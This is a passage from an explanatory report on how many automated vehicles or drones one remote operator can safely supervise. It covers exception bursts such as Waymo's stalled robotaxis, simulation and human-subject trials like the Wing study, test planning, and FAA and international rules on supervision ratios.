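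Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need less confirmation. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes a Waymo director saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". The company also said it had improved staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers. A California law required companies to have a hotline by 1 July 2026 on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

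Three days after that deadline, dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck for a different shared reason, heavy traffic after the Fourth of July fireworks, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). An alert for dark signals does not help when the signals are working. The mayor then asked the state for new standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). The city's February filing had already asked for emergency plans scaled to each company's fleet size and for joint exercises to test them.

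### Simulating stacks and sequences

A planner can work out a single burst of exceptions by hand, but real emergencies develop over time. A storm may force ten drones to take detours, and 20 minutes later several of them may run low on charge at the same time. The NASA subgroup on interventions and exceptions wants to study such cases with Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the same operation many times while randomly varying what goes wrong and when. Aptima says the aim is to show how exceptions "stack and sequence" to affect people. Exceptions stack when several need an operator at once, and their sequence is the order in which they arrive.

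In one run, the program might randomly generate a storm at 3 pm. It would then reroute the drones in the storm's path, subtract the extra charge they use, and raise a low-battery alert for each drone that reaches its limit. The alerts would join an operator's queue, and the program would record which ones the operator answered too late. After thousands of runs with different random events, the analyst could estimate how often a given team would miss deadlines and which combinations of exceptions caused those delays.

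Such a simulation needs several inputs:

- how likely each kind of exception is, and how many vehicles it reaches
- which exceptions make others more likely
- how much time is available, and how long an operator needs
- whether one action can resolve several cases
- what each vehicle does if nobody answers.

Planners can easily overlook the links between exceptions. Suppose each of 20 drones has a 1% chance of an exception in any ten minutes, independently of the others. In 1,000 such periods there will be about 200 exceptions, and three or more will coincide in only about one period. Now suppose instead that all 20 drones have exceptions together in 1% of periods and none at other times. There will still be about 200 exceptions, but in about ten bursts of 20. A simulation that used only each drone's average rate would not reproduce these bursts.

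Simulating rare causes also takes many runs. If a regional power cut affects one shift in 500, a simulation of 1,000 shifts will include about two affected shifts, which is too few to learn from. The analyst can instead put a power cut into every run and scale the results by its real frequency, though someone still has to estimate that frequency.

By July 2025, the subgroup had made good progress on the inputs, but it still had to add likelihood and other missing characteristics before preparing the simulation. In February 2026, Aptima described the subgroup as still developing its methods, so a company can't yet use them to justify a supervision ratio.

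Participants in a related subgroup on validation asked how to tell whether a simulation is good enough. One test would be to reproduce a known burst of requests, such as the one in San Francisco, using only what the company knew beforehand. The test would require the request times and durations, which Waymo has kept confidential.

### One vehicle's fault or the whole fleet's

An operator who receives an alert also has to judge how far the problem extends. *System-Wide Error Attribution in Multi-Vehicle Operations* (Biltekoff, Chancey and Politowicz, 2024), a poster for a human factors conference, calls this the level of "globality" to which a person attributes an automation error. The fault might lie in one component, one vehicle, a group of vehicles or the entire system.

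If one drone in a fleet of 20 has a damaged motor and the operator suspects a fleet-wide fault, the company grounds and inspects the other 19 unnecessarily. If all 20 have the same software fault and the operator blames one drone's motor, the other 19 keep flying when they should be grounded. The poster's argument is theoretical, so it gives a reason to test for these mistakes but doesn't show how often operators make them.

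A second failure can make a shared fault the more likely explanation. Suppose each of 20 drones has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unrelated motor failure in any hour, and a fault affecting the whole fleet appears in one hour out of 1,000. A single unrelated failure occurs in about 2% of hours, so after one failure a local fault is about 20 times as likely as a shared one. Two unrelated failures occur in only about 0.02% of hours. If a shared fault would show up in at least two drones within the hour, then after two failures it is about five times as likely as coincidence.

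Operators can reason this way only if they know about both failures. If a different operator handles each drone, both see what looks like a local fault. The same could happen in a robotaxi centre during a power cut, when each operator answers a question about one dark traffic signal. Waymo's new alert addresses this by counting similar requests across the fleet. The supervisor's screen should show the software version, location and time of each exception together, because affected vehicles are most likely to share these.

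### What each remedy costs

Some remedies give the team more capacity, and others reduce the number of vehicles that need a person at once.

| Remedy | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve staff | Wages for people who are rarely needed | They arrive too late, or can't connect to the vehicles |
| Fewer vehicles in service | Lost fares or deliveries | The company acts after the burst has started |
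| Automatic safe stops | Delay, blocked roads and extra landing sites | Vehicles stop in bad places or run out of energy |
| Group commands | Design, testing and protection against misuse | One wrong command affects every vehicle |
| Handing over a troubled aircraft | A colleague's spare time, and time for a briefing | Every colleague has the same problem |

To clear the 20 stopped cars within four minutes, the example company would need ten operators instead of three. Keeping seven more seats filled around the clock takes at least 28 more employees, if they work 42 hours a week like Aurora's staff. On-call staff cost less, but the burst may be over before they log in. They also need regular practice, because people who help only during emergencies will be slow when one happens.

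Halving the number of cars on the road before a forecast storm or a fireworks display would halve the number that stop at once, and three operators could then clear ten stopped cars in eight minutes. Withdrawing cars during an emergency is slower, because they still have to pass the same unpowered traffic signals on the way to their depots. In San Francisco, reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended service, and the company had to return cars to their depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion.

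Automatic safe stops need no operator at first, so they are the only remedy here that still works when communications fail. But they are much less satisfactory for the people around the vehicles. The cars in Wuhan stopped in the middle of the road, and some of those caught in San Francisco's fireworks traffic drained their batteries while they waited. Twenty drones can't all land on the same emergency pad, so the company has to provide enough landing sites and assign them before the flights begin.

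Group commands are most useful for causes the company has foreseen, such as the airspace closure in NASA's walkthrough with Uber, because the work barely increases with the number of vehicles. But a command has to fit every vehicle that receives it. If an operator marks too large an area as blacked out, a car outside the real blackout might treat a red light hidden by glare as a dead signal and drive through after a brief stop. The company can limit the damage by sending the command to a few cars first and checking the result, which takes a minute or two. It also has to guard the command, since a hacker who could send it would control the whole fleet.

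Under the NASA Langley plan mentioned earlier, an operator hands the "unhealthy" aircraft to a colleague who can concentrate on it if the handoff tasks are quick, after also considering whether they need sustained attention. The pilots in the tabletop study by Wolter and Davikoff mostly preferred to keep the unhealthy aircraft, which they already understood, and give away healthy ones that a colleague could take over faster. In busy airspace, however, they thought it might be safer to keep a healthy aircraft on its approach and hand over an unhealthy one that was cruising.

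The faster approach depends partly on how many aircraft each pilot has. Suppose a colleague needs 45 seconds to take over a healthy aircraft and two minutes to take over a troubled one. A pilot with two aircraft can hand over the healthy one in 45 seconds and focus on the other. A pilot with ten would need almost seven minutes to hand over the nine healthy ones, so handing over the troubled one is faster. These times are invented, and a pilot may need to hand over only one or two healthy aircraft, but Langley's approach of handing over the troubled one should become more attractive as the number of aircraft per pilot rises.

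The company also has to decide who takes the aircraft. Wolter and Davikoff's participants suggested software that tracks everyone's workload and proposes colleagues who have capacity and know the area. The chosen pilot could review the flight before accepting it. Participants gave little support to dedicated standby pilots, because paying people to wait defeats the purpose of having each pilot supervise several aircraft. A colleague could also take over a single task, such as the radio calls, while the original pilot keeps the aircraft.

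Adding a person can also make things worse. A Eurocontrol official told the 2025 meeting that some operations had become confused after adding a second operator without clearly defining the two roles. Operators therefore need to know in advance who commands the aircraft at each moment of a handoff. During a storm that affects everyone's aircraft, perhaps nobody will have time to take over another one, and a handoff then only shifts the work to another busy operator.

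## Testing supervision ratios with human operators

Queueing formulas assume that an operator notices every request, understands it and answers correctly. People don't always do this, so a company that wants one person to supervise 20 drones has to test people doing the task. Estimates like the 12.8 aircraft from NASA's walkthrough with Uber are only opinions and can't replace these tests.

### What to measure

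Many studies rely on measuring workload, the effort a job demands. They usually use NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate six things, such as mental demand and time pressure. Workload is worth measuring because overloaded people make mistakes, but an operator who hasn't noticed that a drone is in trouble can also report a low workload. A test therefore also has to record what operators did and what they knew.

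| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Missed exceptions | Share of exceptions needing a person in which the operator did nothing useful before the deadline |
| Response time | Time from the start of the exception to the operator's first useful action |
| Correctness | Share of responses that were right given what the operator could have found out |
| Situation awareness | How well the operator knows what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next |
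| Workload | Effort, from questionnaires or body sensors |
| Recovery | Time from the end of a burst until response times, errors and awareness return to their earlier level |

As with handovers, response time includes noticing, understanding and acting. A test should time each step separately, because a louder alarm shortens only the time to notice.

Chancey and Politowicz use a standard definition of situation awareness with three levels: perceiving, understanding and projecting. An operator might see a storm cell on the map, understand that it lies on a drone's route, and predict that the detour will leave too little charge to get home. To measure this awareness, researchers stop the simulation at random moments, ask the operator questions and compare the answers with the facts. Asking operators to rate their own awareness is easier, but they can't take account of something they never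 noticed.

An operator who has just cleared a queue of problems may not be ready for the next one. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* describes two studies, with 34 participants in all, designed to test whether workload stays high after the number of drones falls. If it does, a second burst of problems soon after the first will be harder to handle than the same burst after a quiet period.

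### The Oregon State University and Wing trial

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested six working pilots from the drone delivery company Wing. It excluded a seventh because the simulator settings were wrong. The pilots used Wing's delivery software, connected to a simulator, to supervise flights over a 37-by-20-mile area around Dallas and Fort Worth.

Each pilot did two one-hour sessions on the same day. The first had about 30 drones in the air, flying from either 10 or 24 launch sites, which Wing calls nests. In the second, every pilot had 24 nests and an average of 76 drones. Both sessions had six ten-minute parts in the same order: quiet, one approaching crewed aircraft, quiet, two approaching crewed aircraft, quiet, and bad weather.

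The pilots watched a display of crewed traffic. They had to pause new departures if an aircraft was below a certain altitude and either inside or heading for the display's inner circle. The researchers designed the encounters to need attention but not a pause. In the weather part, a text report changed to show high winds or low cloud, and the pilots were supposed to pause deliveries for the rest of the session.

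An algorithm estimated the pilots' workload on a scale of 0 to 100, using data from a chest strap, eye-tracking glasses, a microphone, armbands and a sound meter. A score of 20 to 59 is normal, and 60 or more is overload. The pilots also rated their own workload and answered three awareness questions in each part.

| | 10 nests, fewer drones | 24 nests, fewer drones | 24 nests, more drones |
|---|---|---|---|
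| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Drones available | 120 | 446 | 446 |
| Drones in the air, on average | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Workload from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload from pilots' ratings | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Correct awareness answers | 50 of 54 | 50 of 54 | 104 of 108 |

Workload hardly changed with the number of drones or nests. It was slightly higher when a single aircraft approached than in the quiet parts, and the difference was about the same with 76 drones as with 30. When two aircraft approached, the larger fleet caused a very small increase in the later minutes, but average workload was only 26 to 28, lower than with one aircraft.

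The pilots' awareness was less steady. They answered all 144 questions correctly in the quiet parts and with one approaching aircraft, but only 33 of 36 with two aircraft and 27 of 36 in the weather part. One pilot made two of the three errors with two aircraft, failing to name an approaching aircraft in both sessions. The third error was a "maybe" to a yes-or-no question. The drop with two aircraft is therefore weak evidence of a general problem, but it doesn't rule one out. If one of six pilots tested misses an aircraft, the true share among all such pilots could be anywhere from under 1% to 64%.

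The weather errors are more worrying. In the first session, four of the six pilots apparently hadn't reacted about two minutes after the report changed, and three still hadn't after more than five and a half minutes. They mostly did better in the second session, when they knew what to expect. The delays may be longer than in actual operations, because the researchers couldn't manipulate Wing's real weather tools and showed the report as plain text on a slide. But no one could have detected the delays from the workload scores alone.

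The awareness questions were also easy for most of the hour. In the quiet parts, operators could answer one question correctly by naming any aircraft on the display and the other two by saying "no". The high overall scores are therefore less informative than the scores for the double conflicts and the weather.

### Why 76 drones were hardly more work than 30

Wing's drones receive orders, fly, deliver and respond to many unexpected events without the pilot. The pilot can pause departures, which takes one decision however many drones are flying, or tell drones to land. The researchers left landing commands out of the trial.

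The eye-tracking data support this explanation. The pilots spent 57% of the recorded viewing time on the display of crewed traffic and 19% on Wing's delivery screen. The number of crewed aircraft didn't rise with the number of drones, so the pilots had little extra to watch.

The result therefore applies to highly automated fleets in which individual drones rarely need help and one action can protect all of them. It might not hold for exceptions that affect one drone at a time. The trial included no cases where an occupied garden required an operator to step in. If this happened at one landing in 50, as in the earlier example with 20-minute flights, 30 drones would produce about 1.8 such exceptions an hour and 76 would produce about 4.6.

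Adams and colleagues go too far when they write that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make pilots perform worse. Every pilot had the larger fleet second, so practice could have hidden an increase in workload, and the comparison of nests was between two groups of three people. The larger fleet also shrank from about 90 drones in the first week to 62 in the second, for reasons the researchers couldn't find. Failing to detect a difference among six people doesn't show that there is none. But the trial is good evidence against assuming that every extra drone adds the same amount of work.

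Researchers at NASA Langley and the Florida Institute of Technology were more cautious. According to Aerospace America, operators who saw mock-up screens with ten aircraft said that monitoring so many would significantly reduce their attention. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new screen design. Opinions about still pictures are weaker evidence than Wing's hour-long sessions. But the Langley operators were thinking about monitoring each aircraft, which is a different job from deciding when to pause a whole fleet. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said that the limit depends on what the operator has to do.

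Sadler and Brandt, also at NASA, made a similar point in slides about avoiding other traffic. They cited a 2018 study in which controlling several drones considerably increased workload and reduced awareness, but noted that how many drones one person can handle depends largely on automation and task load.

### The ASSURE A26 study and NASA's simulation

Two other American studies did not test a supervision ratio with people, although they sound as if they did. The first, A26, came from ASSURE, a university research alliance funded by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Adams, Uriarte and colleagues (2022, *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements*) planned a simulation with human operators, but dropped it in 2021 and expanded their computer modelling instead.

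They modelled one supervisor with up to 100 delivery drones flying independently, and another with up to 11 drones of different types working together to light controlled fires along a ridge. For the delivery case, they described 38 unexpected events and ten distractions. They also reviewed about 100 earlier publications and found no field studies of the kind of missions companies envisage. Most of the studies were simulations in which people supervised two to 20 vehicles. These studies relied heavily on self-ratings and rarely measured safety directly, for example by counting collisions or lost aircraft.

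The Wing trial offers a partial check on such models. Its researchers drew on A26 to predict the workload of monitoring drones:

w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here w is the workload with n drones, a is the workload with one, and r sets how quickly workload grows. The formula uses the natural logarithm, ln, because people scan a crowded display more efficiently, so each additional drone adds less workload than the one before. The researchers set r to 0.5, which means that going from 29 drones to 76 raises workload by about 18%.

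Their full model, which also included conflicts, weather and the questions, predicted average workloads of 78 with the smaller fleets and 92 with the larger one, both well into overload. The sensors gave about 29 in every condition. Adams and colleagues attribute the gap to the modelling tool and the lack of accurate models for this kind of job. The sensor figures are also estimates and may be wrong, but the gap is still a reason for companies not to base a ratio on a workload model that nobody has compared with people doing the job.

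In the second study, a NASA simulation described in *Uncrewed Aerial System Traffic Management Beyond Visual Line of Sight*, Petty and Ghatas had five operators at a time each fly one simulated drone in shared airspace, three in one control room and two in another. The five 40-minute scenarios began with separate, uneventful routes and ended with one drone making an emergency landing while another flew straight home. Onboard software moved the drones away from each other.

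Workload ratings barely differed between scenarios. Average mental demand ranged from 3.8 to 4.1 on a ten-point scale and was lowest in the most complicated scenario. Practice may explain this, because participants met the same scenarios in the same order each day. Researchers also stood in for absent participants. Petty and Ghatas therefore call their results exploratory.

The participants' comments show the weakness of self-ratings. On average, participants rated their awareness of surrounding aircraft at 5.6 to 5.8 out of 7, yet some asked for a display showing which aircraft had left its approved route. Because each participant had only one drone, the simulation provides no evidence for any ratio above 1:1, but its scenarios would be useful in a test where each operator has several.

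### Whether communication drives workload

At the NASA working group's July 2025 meeting, Julie Adams, who led the Wing trial, said that communication requirements, not the number of drones, drove changes in workload and performance. DRONELIFE (2026) later described this as a research finding from the meeting. In Aptima's summary, the remark appears after the Wing trial's results, in a closing discussion of three kinds of operation. The Wing trial couldn't have shown this, because the pilots had no contact with staff at the nests and spent only about 0.2% of their viewing time on a mock chat window they had to monitor.

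The idea is still plausible. A pilot can check several healthy drones at a glance but can hold only one conversation at a time, and each call interrupts other work. The air taxi experiment that Saephan and Sadler analysed can't settle the question, because every extra aircraft also brought more radio calls. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary the number of aircraft while keeping the number of calls fixed, then do the reverse.

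Communication may also help explain why proposed ratios differ so much. In July 2026, Wisk (2026) announced that a simulation with NASA had produced evidence that one person could supervise three aircraft. The supervisors spoke directly to air traffic controllers while the aircraft flew between two Bay Area airfields under instrument rules, in routine flights and contingencies. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* lists suitable measures, including communication response times, task delays, awareness and two workload scales, but gives no scores. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell how close the supervisors came to their limits or whether they could have handled a fourth aircraft.

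### Switching between vehicles on the road

*Introducing ROADS* describes a recent experiment in which 23 people guided one to four automated cars at a time through motorway roadworks. In each trial, all the cars' requests arrived together, and participants had 120 seconds to resolve them. They used three techniques: choosing among suggested paths, clicking on waypoints and drawing a path by hand. Each person handled 30 requests in total.

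The average workload rating rose from 5.5 out of 20 with one car to 9.5 with four. Participants left more requests unresolved as the number of cars grew, especially when they drew paths by hand. At the initial zoom level, each car needed at least ten drawn segments but only three choices among suggested paths. Four cars therefore needed at least 40 actions in two minutes when participants drew paths, compared with 12 when they chose from suggestions. Averaged over the route, cars strayed about 25% further from the centre of their lane with four requests than with one.

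A company that changes its operators' controls therefore has to test the ratio again. The figures don't transfer well to a real control centre. Participants were 24 years old on average, had no experience of remote operation and worked without communication delays. They also saw the same roadworks, or a mirror image, every time. A real operator might go from roadworks to a crash and then to a passenger who has fallen ill.

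The experiment measured how long stopped cars went unattended, but not how long people needed to understand a scene. *Introducing ROADS* also cites an earlier project, HAVOC, in which 15 people monitored ten automated lorries and helped with five events. They complained that they couldn't see all around the vehicle and weren't sure when it could drive itself again. Both problems would slow an operator who had just switched to that vehicle.

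Chancey and Politowicz designed an aviation experiment to study how diverting attention affects awareness. Participants watch recordings of two or four air taxis, and a memory task interrupts them for varying periods before they answer questions about the flights. In an earlier experiment they cite, students watched one, two or three videos, and interruptions reduced their understanding of the situation but had no significant effect on what they perceived. If this holds for remote operators, someone returning to a car may see the cones and the lorry straight away but misjudge what they mean. A quick click after switching vehicles would then be a poor sign that the operator is ready to decide.

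Some operators may also have to switch between kinds of vehicle. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), researchers at Cranfield University had 18 people monitor hazards involving ground and aerial vehicles, with information they could see, feel or both. The participants rated their own awareness, so a company interested in vibrating alerts should also test whether the alerts reduce missed exceptions.

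### When too little happens

An operator can also have too little to do. In the Wing trial's second session, the pilots rated their own workload at 18.4 on average, which is close to the lowest possible score of 14.3 and in the range the researchers call underload. Chancey and Politowicz cite research showing that boredom and complacency, like overload, can reduce awareness.

Inattention could explain the missed weather changes, which came near the end of an hour in which workload had gradually fallen. Unfamiliarity with the task is at least as good an explanation, because the pilots did better in the second session, when they rated their workload even lower. The trial shows that underload can occur with 76 drones, but it does not establish how much harm underload does.

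A company whose vehicles need fewer interventions may want to assign more vehicles to each operator. Suppose an operator handles six exceptions an hour and misses 1% of them, which makes six misses in 100 hours. Better software then cuts exceptions to 0.6 an hour, but the operator, who now waits over an hour and a half between them, misses 10%, which is still six misses in 100 hours. This invented example shows why a low intervention rate doesn't by itself justify more vehicles per operator. Giving the operator ten times as many vehicles would restore the earlier workload, but a storm could then affect ten times as many of that operator's vehicles at once.

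A loud enough alarm may make boredom matter less for operators who wait for requests, since they don't need to watch anything. It doesn't help with exceptions the software misses, or with operators who get so few difficult cases that they lose practice.

Aviation regulators at the 2025 meeting favoured giving pilots regular tasks. For example, a pilot could have to check and confirm the weather every ten minutes, which would probably have shortened the long delays in the Wing trial. The tasks have to be useful enough that people don't just click through them, and short enough that they don't become harmful interruptions.

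Operators could also rotate between monitoring, answering requests and other work, though each change requires a briefing and a few minutes to adjust. *NAVI Research Poster* (2025), which covers an Iowa State University student project on robotaxi operators, suggests sending each request to whoever has been inactive longest. Its pilot study had only two participants, so this is still just an idea. A company could also insert practice exceptions into quiet shifts, keeping them clearly separate from commands to real vehicles, and record how many its operators notice.

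None of the experiments described here measured how much these remedies help. A company that relies on one of them should include it in the test and make the sessions as long as a real stretch of duty.

### A test plan

Suppose a drone company wants to go from 10 drones per operator to 20. It recruits 30 operators trained like its regular staff and has them use the real control software with simulated drones. The simulation includes realistic communication delays and all the calls and messages the job involves. Half the operators start with 10 drones and half with 20, and the scenarios change between sessions, so practice doesn't favour either ratio.

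The company divides exceptions by what they require of the operator and tests each class often enough to judge it separately. The table gives numbers for the 20-drone condition.

| Class | Example | Sample | Example pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, with an alert | An occupied garden | 600 exceptions in busy sessions | At least 95% correct and on time |
| Urgent, with an alert | A failing battery | 300 exceptions in busy sessions | None missed |
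| No alert | A wrong weather report that the software accepts | 300 exceptions in busy sessions | At least 90% noticed before the deadline |
| Simultaneous | A closed block of airspace that affects eight drones | 60 bursts | No drone enters the closed airspace; recovery within ten minutes after at least 90% of bursts |
| Rare | One urgent exception in four quiet hours | 60 sessions | None missed |

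The number of exceptions tested limits how low a miss rate the company can demonstrate. If operators miss none of 300 urgent exceptions, the true miss rate is probably below 1%, with 95% confidence. If they miss none in 60 quiet sessions, which take 240 hours, the company can only conclude at the same confidence that the rate is probably below 5%. Putting the rare exceptions into a few busy hours would be cheaper but would remove the long wait that makes them difficult.

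These calculations treat the exceptions as independent, but one person may make the same mistake repeatedly, as the pilot in Wing's double conflicts did. The plan therefore uses 30 operators with ten urgent exceptions each, rather than six operators with 50 each. The company should also report results for each operator, since the average can be good even if one operator misses every unannounced problem.

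Besides these absolute limits, the company should decide beforehand how much worse performance may be with 20 drones than with ten. Suppose it accepts an increase of up to five seconds in average response time, and operators in the test are two seconds slower with 20 drones, with a 95% confidence interval from one second faster to eight seconds slower. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the company hasn't passed and needs more data, because the true delay could still exceed five seconds. Without such a rule, a smaller test would be more likely to pass, because it is less likely to detect a real difference.

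If operators can hand drones to one another, the company has to test the whole team. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) describes a simulation of the effort of coordinating several aircraft between operators. A ratio that works for one person with 20 drones may not work for two people with 40 if they spend much of a storm agreeing on who is controlling which drone.

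In February 2026, the NASA working group's validation subgroup was still developing measures of workload, performance and safety, so for now a company has to justify its own limits. It should write down those limits, the scoring rules and the reasons for excluding any session before testing begins. If operators fail one class of exceptions, the company can change the screen, the procedure or the ratio and repeat the test with new scenarios. Moving the limit or dropping that class from the results would defeat the purpose of setting criteria in advance.

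## Setting a supervision ratio and judging the case for it

A drone company whose operators have each handled 20 drones in a simulator still needs permission to use that ratio in real flights. A regulator can set one maximum ratio for all companies or approve whatever ratio each company can justify.

### A fixed maximum or an approved ratio

A fixed maximum ratio is easy to enforce because an inspector can count the operators and vehicles without understanding the software or trusting the company's figures. This matters while companies keep their request rates secret and have no agreed way to validate a ratio. The limit also stops a company from undercutting careful competitors by employing fewer operators.

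But one number can't suit every operation. In the earlier queueing example, a company with one operator for 33 cars answered far more slowly than a company with nine operators for 300. A maximum of 1:33 would treat the two companies as equally safe. It would also give neither a reason to improve its software or collect evidence, since better results wouldn't allow it more cars per operator.

Approving ratios individually solves that problem. A company whose drones rarely need help can assign more of them to each pilot than one whose pilots make constant radio calls, but it has to produce evidence first. The drawback is that the company defines the events, runs the tests and holds the data, so the regulator needs specialists who can find gaps in the evidence. Small companies may also struggle to pay for hundreds of hours of testing, and an approval can go out of date with the next software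 release.

The best arrangement is probably a low default ratio, with higher ratios for companies that can justify them. American rules for small drones already work this way, with a default of one drone per pilot.

### The one-aircraft rule and its waivers

Part 107 of the US aviation rules covers most commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds. The eCFR's *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) prohibits anyone from flying, commanding or acting as visual observer for more than one drone at a time. The FAA can waive this rule if it finds that the proposed operation would be safe. The applicant must describe the operation completely and justify it, and the FAA can add conditions. Part 107 sets no upper limit on the number of drones a waiver can cover.

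A waiver doesn't relieve the pilot of responsibility for the extra aircraft. The pilot in command must still be able to direct each drone to keep it within the rules, and that duty is not among the rules the FAA can waive. A company therefore can't use a waiver to put 20 drones under a pilot who has no way to influence them.

The FAA can waive the requirement to keep a drone in sight, but not for a company that carries other people's property for payment. Delivery companies therefore use Part 135, which was written for air carriers with pilots on board, and ask for exemptions from the provisions that don't fit. According to the m:N Working Group's *Meeting Summary* (2025), compiled by Aptima, Tim Beglau of the FAA said that the agency may grant exemptions as companies demonstrate how they set up and maintain their control centres. Seven companies were delivering under Part 135 at the time,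 and the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) also gives a total of seven certificated drone companies.

Beglau said the FAA had reviewed research on how people and systems handle emergencies, how they share information, and how closely a human must monitor each aircraft. The agency turned the results into a checklist for Part 108, its planned rule for routine flights beyond visual line of sight.

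### Part 108 is not yet final

The FAA published its proposal for Part 108 on 7 August 2025. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* on 3 December that the final rule had been under review at the White House's regulatory office since 10 July and was legally due by 7 December. Harrison (2026) reported in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the rule's contents were not public when the FAA submitted it. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) expected changes that would address at least some of the objections to the proposal, so companies shouldn't treat the 2025 text as settled.

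The proposal doesn't appear to set a general ratio. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says the agency would evaluate requests to fly multiple drones "on a case-by-case basis". *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Part 108 as a way to fly complex missions without case-specific waivers. That may be true of flying beyond visual line of sight, but a company that wants one person to supervise several drones would still have to make its own case.

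Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* argues that the FAA's draft rule would let one supervisor oversee a whole fleet in some circumstances but only one drone in others, notably under the more restrictive permits. The FAA's fact sheet doesn't mention a one-drone limit, so a company planning its staffing needs to check the final text for one.

The proposal has two kinds of authorisation. A company with a limited fleet flying lower-risk missions would need a permit, which the FAA could issue promptly. Companies with larger fleets, or heavier and faster drones, would need a certificate. The FAA would examine these companies more thoroughly and require a training programme and a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks.

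Certificate holders would also need an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who oversee the flights directly and intervene when necessary. The coordinators are therefore the "operators" in a supervision ratio, and a company couldn't improve that ratio by counting the operations supervisor unless that person also oversaw flights. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate.

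Companies would have to record the time, duration and assigned staff of every flight. An inspector could use those records to work out how many drones each person had in the air at any moment. Companies would also report flight hours, unplanned landings and losses of control or communication, so the FAA could calculate how often these events happen per flight hour. But the fact sheet doesn't list interventions that ended well, so a rise in near misses could go unreported.

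The rule's right-of-way provisions are also unsettled and could affect workload. In its January 2026 *Reopening of Comment Period*, the FAA asked for more comments on them and on electronic conspicuity (equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's position). Under the proposal, drones would give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, but some crewed aircraft that don't would have to give way to drones. In the Wing trial, pilots spent most of their viewing time on crewed traffic. If the final rule makes drones give way more often and software can't handle it alone, each operator may be able to supervise fewer drones.

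### Ratios that regulators described in July 2025

At the NASA working group's meeting in July 2025, Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, said that European operations typically had one pilot for four drones, and that some companies achieved 1:10 beyond visual line of sight. At the same meeting, Scott Griffith of New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority gave a maximum of 1:3 for drones that treat crops.

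The European numbers come from individual approvals. A company submits a Specific Operations Risk Assessment, which describes the dangers to people on the ground and in other aircraft and how the company will control them. The company has to convince the regulator that the operation is safe. The expected workload, including contingencies, limits the number of flights, so a plan that covers only uneventful flights is incomplete.

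New Zealand was still at an early stage, and Griffith described its 1:3 maximum for crop treatment as part of existing operations. That maximum doesn't show that a fourth drone would be unsafe, and crop treatment might seem suited to a high ratio because the drones fly low over fields and mostly within sight. Hately's 1:4 and 1:10 similarly describe what companies had obtained by mid-2025, and he gave no intervention rates or test results with them.

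Some regulators raise the difficulty in steps. Griffith presented a planned New Zealand trial with two aircraft in controlled airspace. The aircraft would first fly the same route at different heights, then one would overtake the other, and finally they would fly in opposite directions. Higher ratios would come later. Transport Canada moves from research to special approvals for individual companies, then to standard operations and new regulations. Working in steps is slower than approving a company's target ratio at once, but each step produces evidence for the next.

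### Why radio calls limit the ratio

Pilots of most larger uncrewed aircraft have to talk to air traffic controllers by voice. Each controller manages a block of airspace, called a sector, and generally uses one radio frequency for it. A pilot with five aircraft in four sectors would have to follow four frequencies, and two controllers might call at once.

Better flight software doesn't solve this problem, because the pilot can still answer only one controller at a time. Lacher also suggests that late or repeated answers might spread delays to other traffic. Controllers might have to leave larger gaps around aircraft whose pilots respond slowly, so the airspace would hold fewer aircraft. One company's supervision ratio could then impose costs on other airlines.

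Uncrewed Systems reports that current American experimental flights with several aircraft per pilot take place mainly around Dallas, in special airspace where they don't routinely have to interact with air traffic control. The high ratios in the Wing trial therefore don't apply to an air taxi or cargo plane that needs a controller's instructions.

The NASA subgroup behind Lacher's white paper discussed three ways to reduce the need for voice calls:

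- Aircraft could use sensors, shared flight plans and automatic avoidance to keep clear of others without a controller's help.
- Controllers could approve lightly used areas near airports in advance, so that aircraft could fly there without individual clearances.
- An aircraft could have its own pilot in busy airspace and share one elsewhere.

Sharing a pilot for only part of the flight would save less labour than the highest ratio suggests. Suppose a company has ten cargo aircraft on one-hour flights, and each needs its own pilot for the first and last ten minutes. On average, 3.3 aircraft need their own pilots at any moment. Even if one more pilot can supervise all the remaining aircraft, the company needs an average of 4.3 pilots for ten aircraft, a ratio of about 1:2.3. It needs more pilots when several aircraft arrive together.

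The white paper also considers assigning one remote pilot to each controller's sector. That pilot would have only one frequency to follow, but an aircraft crossing four sectors would need three handoffs. The subgroup made no recommendation and thought all these ideas needed more research and testing.

### What road rules require of remote operators

Road rules deal mainly with what a remote person may do and who may do it. Most leave the supervision ratio to the company or the terms of its licence.

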